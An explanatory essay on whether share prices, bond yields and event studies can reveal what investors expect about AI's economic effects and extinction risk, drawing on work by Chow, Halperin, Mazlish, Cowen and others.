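# Whether stock prices reveal what markets expect of AI risk

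## How share prices carry expectations about AI

A share is a part-ownership of a company, and its price depends largely on what investors expect the company to earn. Artificial intelligence may change those earnings a great deal, taking customers from some firms and enriching others. Governments may restrict it, and some researchers think it could cause human extinction. Investors who expect any of these outcomes have a reason to buy or sell, so economists have asked whether share prices reveal what investors as a group expect of AI and its dangers. They have asked the same about stock indexes, which are weighted averages of many share prices and serve as measures of the whole market. Because several factors affect prices, inferring an expectation from them requires some theory.

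### Payoffs and discount factors

The theory starts from present value. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, write the price of an asset with one future payoff as

V = E[M × Y]

where V is today's price, Y is the payoff, and E is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. M is the discount factor: what a unit of money in a given future state is worth to investors today. A share pays out over many years, so its price is the sum of many such terms.

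M differs between states because an extra dollar matters more to people in a slump than in a boom. A hypothetical share will pay $110 next year in a boom and $60 in a slump, each with probability one half. If M is 0.90 in the boom and 1.00 in the slump, the share's price is 0.5 × 0.90 × 110 + 0.5 × 1.00 × 60 = $79.50. A safe bond that pays $1 in either state costs 95 cents. Discounted at the bond's rate, the share's average payoff of $85 would be worth $80.75. Its price is $1.25 lower to compensate investors for risk, because the share pays most when an extra dollar matters least to them.

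The share price can move for three reasons. Expected profits can change. Interest rates can rise, which lowers M in both states. Investors can also become more afraid of slumps. If M becomes 0.85 in the boom and 1.05 in the slump, the bond still costs 95 cents but the share drops to $78.25, even though expected profits haven't changed. Andrews and Farboodi study bonds because a safe bond has a fixed payoff, so only M can move its price.

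If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to spend the money, so M is zero. If extinction has a 10% probability in the example, and boom and slump split the remaining 90% equally, the share falls to $71.55 and the bond to 85.5 cents. Both lose a tenth of their value, so the share still costs as much as 83.7 bonds. Andrews and Farboodi prove that, in general, the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay in the same period depends only on what investors expect in states where M is above zero. Comparing one share with another therefore reveals nothing about the probability of extinction itself. An extinction hazard (the probability per year that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far) lowers prices much as a higher interest rate would, if nothing else changes.

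The effect of a changed expectation on a share price also depends on which years' dividends it affects. *A Stock Return Decomposition Using Observables* (Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2025) gives two examples. If the dividend expected in year ten makes up 2% of today's price, raising that dividend by 10% lifts the price by only 0.2%. If dividends from year ten onwards make up 90% of the price, adding one percentage point to the discount rate for year ten alone lowers the price by about 0.9%. So investors could hold a strong belief about AI profits in one distant year with little effect on the price, while a modest change in interest rates for that year would change the value of every dividend from then on.

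Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen split the movements of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 2005 to 2023 into the effects of expected dividends, interest rates and the risk premium. Changes in expected dividends account for most of the index's total gain of 144%. From year to year, however, the contributions of interest rates and the risk premium varied two to three times as much as that of dividends. The 2008 crash came from a higher risk premium and, to a lesser degree, lower expected earnings. The 2022 fall came from higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

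AI share prices are harder to interpret in 2026 because government borrowing costs have climbed. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) point out in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, a summary of work at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that higher bond yields could push down the value of AI-related assets. AI shares could then fall even if nobody's expectations about AI had changed. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) suggests that AI investment may itself be helping to push up real interest rates by adding to the demand for capital. Good news about AI profits may then coincide with higher discount rates, which would partly offset its effect on the share index.

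A high share price relative to current earnings does not prove that investors expect fast growth, because they may be content with a lower return. *The Return of Return Dominance* compares portfolios of expensive and cheap American shares and attributes over 75% of the differences in their price-earnings ratios to differences in later returns.

### Four risks under one name

"AI risk" can mean at least four things to an investor, and they do not hurt the same firms.

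Displacement risk is the risk that AI takes revenue from existing firms or income from workers. Companies that sell work an AI model can do are exposed to it. In early February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced a legal tool for tasks such as reviewing documents and sorting non-disclosure agreements. Shares of Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell legal information and software, then fell, as Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) of the consultancy Brattle Group describe in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*.

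Policy risk is the risk that law, regulation or an agreed slowdown limits AI development or its profits. The firms exposed to it are AI developers, chip makers and hyperscalers (the large technology companies that build and rent out data centres). A legal publisher might well gain from a strict AI law, because the law would hold back the new AI products that compete with it.

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes society-wide losses, up to human extinction. It threatens every firm at once, but in a disaster short of extinction some companies would fare better than others, and their shares might be worth owning for that reason.

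Financing risk is the risk that spending on AI won't earn back the money borrowed and invested. It falls on AI companies, their suppliers and their lenders, which are often the same firms. Vamvakidis and Wu describe 14 circular deals since 2023, in which AI firms received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt and promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. If one of those AI firms runs into trouble, its investor loses money on its stake and also loses the sales it expected. Hyperscalers now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The Bank of England puts their total financial exposure above $4 trillion, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*.

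Financing risk exists even if AI meets expectations. The Business Times also reports that, according to the IMF, AI capabilities may need less investment than expected. A cheap and very capable model could ruin the owner of a half-empty data centre while speeding up displacement. A fall in chip makers' shares could therefore, on its own, reflect fear of regulation, fear of bad debts, or excitement about a cheaper way to build the same thing. Shares in the firms that AI threatens help distinguish these explanations, because they should rise in response to a credible limit on AI but not to a cheaper model.

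### Diversifiable and economy-wide risk

Investors can get rid of some risks, which economists call diversifiable, by owning shares in many companies. If the shares of 100 companies each typically move 2% a day for unrelated reasons, an equal holding of all of them typically moves only 0.2%, because independent rises and falls mostly offset each other. The typical move shrinks with the square root of the number of companies. Economy-wide risk affects all the shares together, so diversifying doesn't remove it.

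In the capital asset pricing model, which MacKinlay (1997) summarises in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, a share's expected return depends on how closely it moves with the whole market. Investors demand a higher expected return from a share that falls when other shares fall, which they get by paying less for it today. They demand no extra return for risks they could have removed by diversifying. A risk that changes the expected return investors demand is called a priced risk.

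Investors can sometimes diversify away the risk of displacement. If a publisher loses a dollar of profit and a listed AI company gains it, someone who owns both is no poorer. Diversification doesn't help if the winner is a private company whose shares the public cannot buy, or if the dollar goes to customers as lower prices. Financing risk starts in one sector, but debt can spread it to others, and the Bank of England thinks the "complex, circular and opaque" funding of AI makes that more likely. No portfolio can protect investors against extinction.

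### The efficient-market hypothesis

Reading expectations from prices also assumes that prices respond to what investors know. Under the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already contain the information available to investors. *Event Studies*, an online textbook chapter, credits this idea to Eugene Fama's work of 1970. If the hypothesis holds, only news moves prices, and it does so at once. Investors can still be wrong about the future, but they cannot profit from what everyone already knows. The evidence for the strict version is weak. Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, find that the unpredictable part of news text predicts returns for up to 18 months, partly because investors underreact to negative topics. This weakens the argument that a calm market proves AI warnings are empty. Much daily movement also has no obvious cause. In a live test on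 nearly 2,000 earnings announcements, the best AI models explained about 17% of same-day share moves, according to the University of Chicago's *How AI is starting to explain stock-price moves*. Some selling is forced. Realtid's *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader* describes how Situational Awareness, a hedge fund with concentrated AI positions, had to sell in July 2026 after losses on borrowed money led to demands for more collateral. Economists also disagree about whether prices swing more than they should. Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2026), in *Why People Disagree About What Drives Stock Prices*, trace that dispute to differing forecasts of long-run returns.

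### The event study

An event study compares share returns around a dated piece of news with the returns expected without it. MacKinlay sets out the usual procedure.

The researcher first fixes the date of the news and an event window around it, often the day itself and the next one, since companies tend to publish after trading closes. Next comes an estimation window, for example the 120 trading days before the event window. The two do not overlap, because otherwise the event would distort the estimate of what is normal. Over the estimation window the researcher fits a straight line:

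R = a + b × (market return)

R is the share's expected return, a is its own average drift, and b is how strongly it follows the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus R.

Suppose a share has a = 0 and b = 1.2, and it falls 8% on a day when the market falls 1%. The line predicts a fall of 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −8% − (−1.2%) = −6.8%. The next day the share gains 1% and the market gains 0.5%. The predicted gain is 0.6%, so the abnormal return is +0.4%. Adding the two abnormal returns gives a cumulative abnormal return of −6.4%.

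Whether −6.4% is statistically significant depends on how much the share's abnormal return normally varies. If that return typically strays 2% from zero on a quiet day, it typically strays 2 × √2, or about 2.8%, over two days. Dividing −6.4 by 2.8 gives roughly −2.3. Chance alone produces a value beyond 2 in either direction about one time in twenty, so this result narrowly passes the customary test. Over a 20-day window, the typical variation grows to 8.9%, and the same −6.4% would be indistinguishable from it.

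One share's movement on one date is weak evidence, so MacKinlay recommends averaging across many events. His example uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large American firms between 1989 and 1993. He calls an announcement good news if earnings beat analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5%, and bad news if they fell short by more than 2.5%. On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was 0.965% for good-news firms, with a standard error (the typical error of the average) of 0.104%, and −0.679% for bad-news firms. Chance is very unlikely to explain either average. Shares in firms whose earnings were close to the forecast hardly moved.

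AI news rarely falls on hundreds of separate dates. A model release or a new law affects many companies on the same day, so if the shares of thirty software firms fall together, that is closer to one observation than to thirty. MacKinlay handles this by treating the firms as a single portfolio.

### The benchmark problem

Subtracting the market return also subtracts any effect the news had on the whole market, a weakness that matters more for AI news than for ordinary company news. If the AI news in the example above caused the market's 1% fall, then it caused all of the share's 8% fall, and the event study misses 1.2 points of it. If the news instead drags the market down 5% and the share down 6%, the abnormal return is zero, and a researcher who looks only at that number will conclude that the news had no effect.

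An index's return is the weighted average of its members' returns, so the weighted average of their b values is 1 and that of their a values is 0. If the weights stay fixed, the weighted average of all abnormal returns is zero every day, whatever the news. Abnormal returns can therefore show which firms lost more than the rest, but not that every firm lost.

Researchers often include an industry index when they estimate what a stock would have returned without an event, but the event can move the index too. Johannesson and colleagues give two examples. When Intel disclosed manufacturing delays in July 2020, its competitor AMD rose and pulled up any chip index that included it, so Intel's abnormal return overstated the damage. When American regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug in June 2021, Eli Lilly also rose because it was developing a similar drug, and an index that included Lilly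 could hide part of Biogen's gain. Johannesson and colleagues expect this problem to be more common with AI, because a model release or a regulatory change can affect several industries at once.

Their suggested fixes include leaving affected firms out of the index, building a different index, and looking at price movements within the day. These work best when few firms are affected. AI-linked shares now make up a large part of the stock market, as the IMF notes in The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026), so an index without them would represent the market poorly.

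An error in the estimate of b matters more on days when the market moves sharply. If the estimate is off by 0.2, the resulting error is 0.1 percentage points when the market moves 0.5%, and 1.2 points when it moves 6%. In *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) re-examined a well-known study of the 2008 crisis, which had found that firms with political connections gained when the next Treasury Secretary's name came out. The effect disappeared when they compared those firms with a mix of other shares that had previously moved like them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu also distrust long windows and events whose timing is correlated with market conditions. Estimates from short windows around many roughly random dates hold up well, and subtracting the market's movement hardly changes them.

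That suggests avoiding the benchmark problem by measuring each share's return against its own past average, without subtracting the market's movement. MacKinlay tried this on his earnings data and reached the same conclusions, but the standard error for good news rose from 0.104% to 0.130%. For AI news that affects the whole market, the extra noise is probably worth accepting if there are enough dates to average over.

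## The view that a calm market expects no upheaval

Someone who knew that AI would soon transform the economy, or wreck it, could buy or sell now and profit when everyone else caught up, and those trades would move prices. If prices look ordinary, the people with the most to gain from foresight presumably don't expect anything extraordinary. The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) argues that financial markets combine the views of many sophisticated investors who risk money on their convictions, so a real belief in economic transformation should show in asset prices.

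*What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* applies the argument to shares. By its reasoning, if there were a 10% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, shares in a leading AI company such as Google should have cost far more than they did, because such a system could do every economically relevant task better than people and would be worth a large part of world output.

The most developed version of this view uses interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set it out in an online essay in January 2023 and expanded it that November in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. By transformative AI they mean AI that changes human life as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They consider "aligned" AI, which pushes world economic growth above 30% a year, and "unaligned" AI, which causes human extinction. They reject share prices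 as evidence, mainly because extinction would make even AI companies' shares worthless.

### Why growth and extinction both raise interest rates

People save in order to have more later. If they expect to be enormously rich in 20 years, an extra dollar then will matter little to them, and if they expect to be dead it won't matter at all. Either way they have less reason to save. Lenders then have less money to lend, and borrowers must offer a higher real interest rate to get it. In its simplest form the relationship is

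r = ρ + δ + γ × g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is time preference (how much people favour the present simply because it is the present), δ is the extinction hazard and g is the growth rate of consumption. The last symbol, γ, measures risk aversion, or how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Chow and colleagues fold δ into ρ, but the arithmetic is the same.

Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 1. With 2% growth and no extinction hazard, the real interest rate is 3%. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but the extinction hazard were 5% a year, the rate would be 8%.

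Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, if it does, so Chow and colleagues also built a model with uncertain dates. They took yearly probabilities from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, which rise from 2% to 4%, and assumed a 15% chance that the AI, once built, kills everyone. Otherwise growth jumps from 1.8% to 30%. The 30-year real rate in this model is 5.9%, against 2.8% in a world with no prospect of transformative AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They put the gap between 2.8% and 1.6% down to the simplicity of the model, which leaves out saving as a precaution, and ask readers to look at the difference that AI makes:

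| Probability of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |

Real rates in their data never went above 5%, so they conclude that investors give very little weight to transformative AI within ten years.

The lower rows are much less decisive. American 30-year real rates rose by about two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues themselves attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. An extra half point from AI would be invisible among movements of that size. A 1% annual risk of extinction would also be hard to see, because it adds only one point to the rate, yet it amounts to a 26% chance that humanity is gone within 30 years. Nothing in the bond market contradicts the belief that the risk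 is that high.

The interest rate also can't show whether investors expect rapid growth or extinction. When Chow and colleagues raise the chance that AI is unaligned from 0% to 100%, the rate in their model rises only from 5.8% to 6.3%. After 15 years of 30% growth, people would consume about 51 times as much, and with γ at 1 an extra dollar would be worth about a fiftieth as much to them. After extinction it would be worth nothing, so the two outcomes have nearly the same effect on the price of a bond.

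### The evidence from bonds

Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Earlier researchers mostly estimated real rates by subtracting expected inflation from ordinary bond yields, but expected inflation is hard to estimate. Chow and colleagues instead used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, because their yields are already close to a real interest rate. The data cover the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia and go back to 1985 at the earliest. Because the periods overlap and the four economies move together, there are far fewer independent cases than data points.

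For a larger sample, they used professional forecasts of growth and inflation in 89 countries over 30 years. Among countries with inflation-linked bonds, when expected growth is one percentage point higher, the real rate is about 0.6 points higher. In the wider sample, where they had to subtract forecast inflation from ordinary yields, the real rate is 0.19 points higher. Their estimates of γ from changes in forecasts average 0.53. With that value instead of the 1 used in the example above, growth of 30% would still put the real rate near 17%.

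The 2023 paper concludes that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates, and the abstract of its December 2024 revision, reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), repeats the claim. The 2023 paper supports it only with correlations, since a causal test using patents was still in progress. Expected growth explains about a quarter of the variation in real rates at best, and 1% in the wider sample. The correlations are decent evidence that the two move in the same direction, but much weaker support for inferring a growth forecast from a bond yield. Expected growth was also nowhere near 30% in any country in the data.

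There is even less evidence on extinction. Chow and colleagues searched for studies of how real rates respond to existential risk and found essentially none, so they rely on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. So people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future, although that does not necessarily change the interest rate of a whole economy.

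Fear of a catastrophe with survivors would probably lower real interest rates rather than raise them, because people save more to prepare for a disaster they may live through, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. A low rate is therefore evidence against expected extinction but could be consistent with widespread fear of a lesser AI disaster.

### Distant AI or mispriced bonds

Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years, or investors are badly mistaken and anyone who knows better can profit. They estimate the possible profit from American government bonds. Privately held Treasuries were worth about $17 trillion, and a one-point rise in interest rates lowers their value by about 4%. A three-point rise would therefore cost their owners about $2 trillion, roughly half of it on bonds with more than ten years to run. They doubt that professional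 investors would pass up $1 trillion, so they lean towards the view that transformative AI is far off.

Halperin still held this view three years later, although interest rates had risen. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on March 31, he put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He said investors did not expect 30% growth within five or ten years, and maybe not within 20. He thought monetary policy and the fight against inflation had probably caused most of the rise in rates since the pandemic, and that AI companies' borrowing to build data centres was probably adding to it. He conceded that growth of 5% a year, which he would find astounding, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

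Rates have risen 1.15 percentage points since the end of 2022, about as much as a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add in the 2023 model. Many other things also push rates up, so the rise is not enough to conclude that investors have adopted that forecast. The same caution applies to reading the low rates of 2022 as a forecast of no transformative AI. Rates are better evidence about very short timelines, because the 13-point rise expected in that case would be hard to miss.

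### When fast growth would not raise rates

The argument from growth assumes that richer people value an extra dollar less. The economist Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects that growth also brings better goods. If a dollar will buy something in 2045 that no money can buy today, people might want to save more, and rates could fall. Chow and colleagues accept part of this, writing that new goods could keep an extra dollar as valuable as before, in which case fast growth would leave real rates unchanged. They also concede that if people care only about how much they consume compared with everyone else, a boom that lifts everyone equally gives nobody a reason to save less. Neither exception applies to the risk of extinction, which would still raise rates.

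Inequality is a more serious difficulty. If a few owners of AI companies get rich while most people lose their wages, the majority have good reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that the wealthy have most influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30% could hardly happen without benefiting the whole economy. The economist Caleb Maresca has since modelled the question twice and reached opposite answers. His *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that households with more wealth when the technology arrives will control more of the AI labour, and finds that interest rates rise substantially beforehand. His 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models households that differ from one another and an AI that automates most human work. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest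 rate falls to near zero, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares climbs from 6% to over 20%. If that model is right, low bond yields don't show that investors expect ordinary growth.

### The challenge to short the market

The popular version of the argument has no equations. Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution, introduced the interest-rate essay to his readers there in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023). He argues that people who predict an AI catastrophe should be "short the market", meaning they should hold positions that gain when share prices fall. In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he addresses this challenge to effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. He lists ten excuses he has heard and calls them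 "first-order wrong". He argues that once people seriously consider the trade, they will start to see market prices as a referendum on their predictions, and that prices do not support those predictions.

The classic way to go short is to borrow a share, sell it and hope to buy it back for less. Cowen recommends put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a fixed date. Suppose a stock index stands at 100, and a one-year put with a fixed price of 70 costs $1. If the index falls to 40, the put is worth $30. If the index stays above 70, the buyer loses only the $1. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts and thinking of them as insurance.

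A put pays nothing if everyone is dead, but Cowen answers that it only has to pay when investors become frightened, and that most bad scenarios include a period of visible trouble first. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he adds that anyone who expects no fall in prices before the end is predicting that no event or argument will ever persuade more investors of the danger. Some pessimists say that AI systems would control all infrastructure before anybody began to worry. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen replies that these pessimists are already worried, and asks why only they would foresee this.

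This works well against someone who expects years of worsening accidents, but it doesn't show that puts are a good buy for every pessimist. In the example above, the put breaks even on average if the index falls to 40 about once in 30 years. Someone who sees a 4% chance of AI catastrophe each year, but thinks only half of those catastrophes would cause a crash while the exchanges still worked, expects a payout from AI once in 50 years. Ordinary crashes improve the odds, and insurance can be worth buying even if it loses money on average, though less so if the buyer expects to have only a few months to spend the payout. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk*, another common answer is that nobody can act on the belief at all, because markets stay irrational about events that nobody can foresee.

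Many people who worry about AI also expect it to make a great deal of money first. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that they mostly give him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia. Cowen is unimpressed by such purchases, since a person can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on shares. He has a point, because owning Nvidia shows a belief in AI progress but very little about the owner's view of extinction. By the same logic, not shorting stocks reveals little about that view either. Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints a portfolio model in which a high estimated probability of doom makes an investor want to consume more now but doesn't, by itself, reduce the amount of shares they should hold.

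### Who would have to trade

Prices can reveal AI risk only if somebody with enough money acts on that risk. Most government bonds belong to institutions such as pension funds and banks. A pension fund must be able to pay its members in 2045 if humanity survives, so even a manager who thinks extinction is more likely can't sell the fund's long-term bonds for that reason. A hedge fund trader has more freedom but little reason to bet on extinction, because nobody would be alive to pay a bonus if the trader were right, and the trader would probably be fired if the bet were wrong.

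Traders can still profit if other investors change their minds soon enough, so they need to forecast what the rest of the market will believe in a year or two rather than whether humanity will survive. Some commenters on Chow and colleagues' essay doubted that traders had considered transformative AI at all. One noted that Jane Street, a large trading firm, does not use its own money for bets on interest rates that might take years to pay off. Others answered that AI was getting enormous publicity and that investors have every incentive to look for important probabilities they have been ignoring.

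The same readers argued about COVID-19. American share prices began to crash on February 20, 2020. Some of the commenters had been preparing for weeks by then, and a few people made large profits from puts they had bought before the crash. One reader thought that investors had reasonably waited for confirmed spread outside China. Whether or not the wait was reasonable, rising case counts soon made the pandemic obvious to everyone, and the people who had bet on it were alive to collect their profits. An investor who bets on AI extinction can profit only if the rest of the market becomes convinced of the danger before the extinction happens.

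Chow and colleagues argue that a person would refuse to bet on rising rates only if they expected an overnight catastrophe and doubted that investors would see any of it coming. They suggest shorting long-term government bonds, which would have done well so far. Rates have risen 1.15 points since 2022, which would take roughly 23% off the price of a bond fund that loses 20% for each point. But a pessimist would have made that money whether or not AI contributed to the rise.

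Chow and colleagues also describe borrowing and spending as a trade that doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion. Suppose a person thinks humanity has a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at no interest. On average the person expects to repay only $5, because half the time there will be nobody to repay. Borrowing stays attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%. The person could spend the money on enjoyment, but Chow and colleagues would prefer that it go to AI safety research.

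This is the trade the theory implies, and if enough people made it, real rates would rise. A reply to the essay, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis), objects that no individual can consume enough to move rates. If a thousand believers each sold $10 million of Treasuries and spent the proceeds, their sales would total $10 billion, or 0.06% of the $17 trillion that private investors held. Most people also can't borrow at the government's rate. By the equation above, someone who expects 2% growth and a 3% extinction hazard should be willing to borrow at any real rate below 6%. That person would take a 30-year loan at 2.75%, but few lenders offer one without a house as security, and credit cards charge far more than 6%.

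## The view that share prices cannot show catastrophic risk

The argument from interest rates began partly as a rejection of share prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make the fullest case against using share prices in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to their online essay. They call trying to extract AI expectations from share prices "simply futile" and give four reasons.

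### Four objections to reading AI from shares

The objection they consider most important is that extinction would make AI companies' shares worthless. Suppose a share costs $100, and investors now expect profits 25% higher than before if all goes well. If they also now see a 20% chance that AI kills everyone before those profits arrive, the share is worth 0.8 × $125, which is still $100. Its price hasn't moved, although investors have changed their expectations about both profits and extinction.

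Even if AI goes well, the profits may not reach shareholders. When the essay appeared, OpenAI had committed to capping its investors' profits, and other companies might have signed a "windfall clause", a promise to give away profits above some threshold. Chow and colleagues also find it very plausible that a state would try to seize a company that built transformative AI. Investors could therefore expect transformative AI and still pay little for shares in the company that builds it.

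The developers that matter may also be private. If investors expect OpenAI to make a breakthrough within a year, an index of listed companies may not show it. A stock-market listing such as Anthropic's would remove part of this difficulty, and private companies have listed partners whose shares may reflect their prospects. One reader of the essay estimated what OpenAI might be worth to Microsoft, which was then planning to invest $10 billion in it and was rumoured to be able to receive up to $105 billion in return. Microsoft's market value was about ten times its yearly revenue, so the reader multiplied the $105 billion by ten and put the gain at about $1 trillion, or 60% of the company's value. Another reader corrected this, because the multiple applies to revenue that recurs every year and the $105 billion was a total. Spread over ten years, it would add about 6% to Microsoft's value. Microsoft's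 shares rose by about 1% when it announced the deal, no more than on an ordinary day, though investors had probably been expecting the news.

The last objection is that transformative AI would raise both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them. If both doubled, share prices would not change. Halperin still held this view in the 2026 interview with the Mercatus Center, where he said that extinction risk lowers share prices while faster growth might or might not raise them. Chow and colleagues add in their 2023 paper that land and commodity prices are no easier to interpret. Land and commodities could become very valuable if AI replaces labour but still needs land and raw materials, though extinction would make them worthless too.

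Only the extinction objection is about catastrophe. The other three are about whether share prices show progress in AI, and a better choice of shares can partly answer them.

### Barnett's reply about chipmakers

The essay linked to AI forecaster Matthew Barnett's suggestion to watch chipmakers' shares as an example of what not to do. In a comment addressed to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, Barnett weakly agrees with almost all their arguments but thinks they overstate the conclusion. He proposes comparing chipmakers with the rest of the stock market. A rise in interest rates lowers the value of both, so the comparison removes much of its effect. If chipmakers still outperform the market, investors probably expect them to earn more than other companies.

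Chipmakers also suit the purpose because most are publicly traded, and Barnett thinks private competitors would struggle to displace them. Whichever laboratory builds the most capable AI will need their products, even if the laboratory's own shares are not for sale. He points out that Nvidia's shares had risen about 161% in less than a year. Chow and colleagues had advertised a similar cumulative return, 162%, for a long-term bet on interest rates.

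The comparison answers the objection about private developers and most of the objection about discount rates. It is less helpful on seizure, because a government that nationalised an AI laboratory might also tax or take over its suppliers. Another commenter objected that nobody knows what Nvidia would be worth without an AI boom. The company was worth about $400 billion at the time, and no calculation could show how much of that came from expectations about AI. Measuring how the price changes after AI news avoids part of this problem, because the price before the news serves as the baseline.

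On extinction, Barnett's method has nothing to offer, because extinction would wipe out chipmakers and supermarkets alike.

### How growth can hide extinction risk in an index

A whole stock index should fall if investors come to fear extinction. To see by how much, suppose that all companies together pay a dividend that grows at the same rate as consumption, g, and that growth is certain. Investors discount those dividends at the real interest rate from the simple model of saving, r = ρ + δ + γ × g, where ρ is time preference, δ is the extinction hazard and γ is risk aversion. A dividend that grows at g for as long as humanity survives costs 1 / (r − g) times its current level. Substituting for r gives

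price / dividend = 1 / (ρ + δ + (γ − 1) × g)

In this calculation, a higher growth rate raises future dividends, which accounts for the −1, and raises the discount rate, which accounts for the γ. Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Equity Duration and Interest Rates*, derive a more general formula that allows for uncertainty and for dividends that rise faster than consumption. They don't consider extinction, but a constant extinction hazard enters the formula exactly as time preference does.

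If ρ is 4%, γ is 0.5, growth is 2% and there is no extinction hazard, the denominator is 4% − 1% = 3%, and shares cost 33.3 times their dividends. If investors then learn of a 1% annual extinction hazard, the denominator rises to 4% and the ratio drops to 25. Companies still pay the same dividend today, so share prices fall by a quarter.

If investors learn at the same time that growth will be 4%, the denominator is 4% + 1% − 2% = 3%, and the ratio returns to 33.3. An unchanged index is therefore consistent both with no news and with news that growth will double and humanity will face a new 1% annual risk of extinction. The table repeats the calculation for other values of γ.

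| Extinction hazard | Growth | Ratio if γ = 0.5 | Ratio if γ = 1 | Ratio if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 33.3 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| 1% | 2% | 25.0 | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| 0% | 4% | 50.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| 1% | 4% | 33.3 | 20.0 | 11.1 |

Growth hides the hazard only if γ is below 1. If γ is exactly 1, growth has no effect on the ratio and the hazard has its full effect. If γ is 2, fast growth and extinction both push share prices down, so a flat index would be decent evidence that investors expect neither. The claim that a calm index is compatible with any expectation therefore depends on the value of γ, which economists disagree about.

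Economists usually argue about this in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people shift their spending from one year to another when interest rates change. In this model it equals 1/γ, so growth lowers the price-dividend ratio when the elasticity is below one. Chow and colleagues reverse this in both the essay and the 2023 paper, where they write that growth lowers share prices if the elasticity is greater than one. The slip doesn't affect their conclusion that the direction of the effect is unclear. The example in the paper also has the right sign, since an elasticity of 0.1, which other economists estimated from mortgage borrowers' choices, would make share prices fall strongly on news of faster growth.

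They say macroeconomists often assume the elasticity is below one, while economists who study asset prices typically assume it is above one. Their estimates of γ average 0.53, almost the value in the example, although they put little weight on the exact figure. If that figure is roughly right, good news about growth could hide bad news about survival.

Past share prices give less support to this view. Gormsen and Lazarus used professional forecasts to split changes in long-term real interest rates into parts due to expected growth, uncertainty and "pure discounting", which covers everything that acts like a change in time preference. American share returns had only a small, statistically insignificant relation to the growth part, but a rise of one percentage point in pure discounting lowered share prices by about 20%. On that evidence, a new and lasting 1% extinction hazard would be easy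 to see in share prices, and ordinary growth news would do little to hide it.

But AI might not produce ordinary growth. If it moves income from workers to the owners of companies, dividends will grow faster than consumption, which has the same effect as a lower γ in Gormsen and Lazarus's version of the formula. With γ at 1 and dividends growing one and a half times as fast as consumption, the ratios are the same as in the γ = 0.5 column. The formula is also unsuited to explosive growth. With γ at 0.5 and no hazard, permanent growth of 8% would already make the price infinite, so 30% growth only makes sense in the formula if it is temporary.

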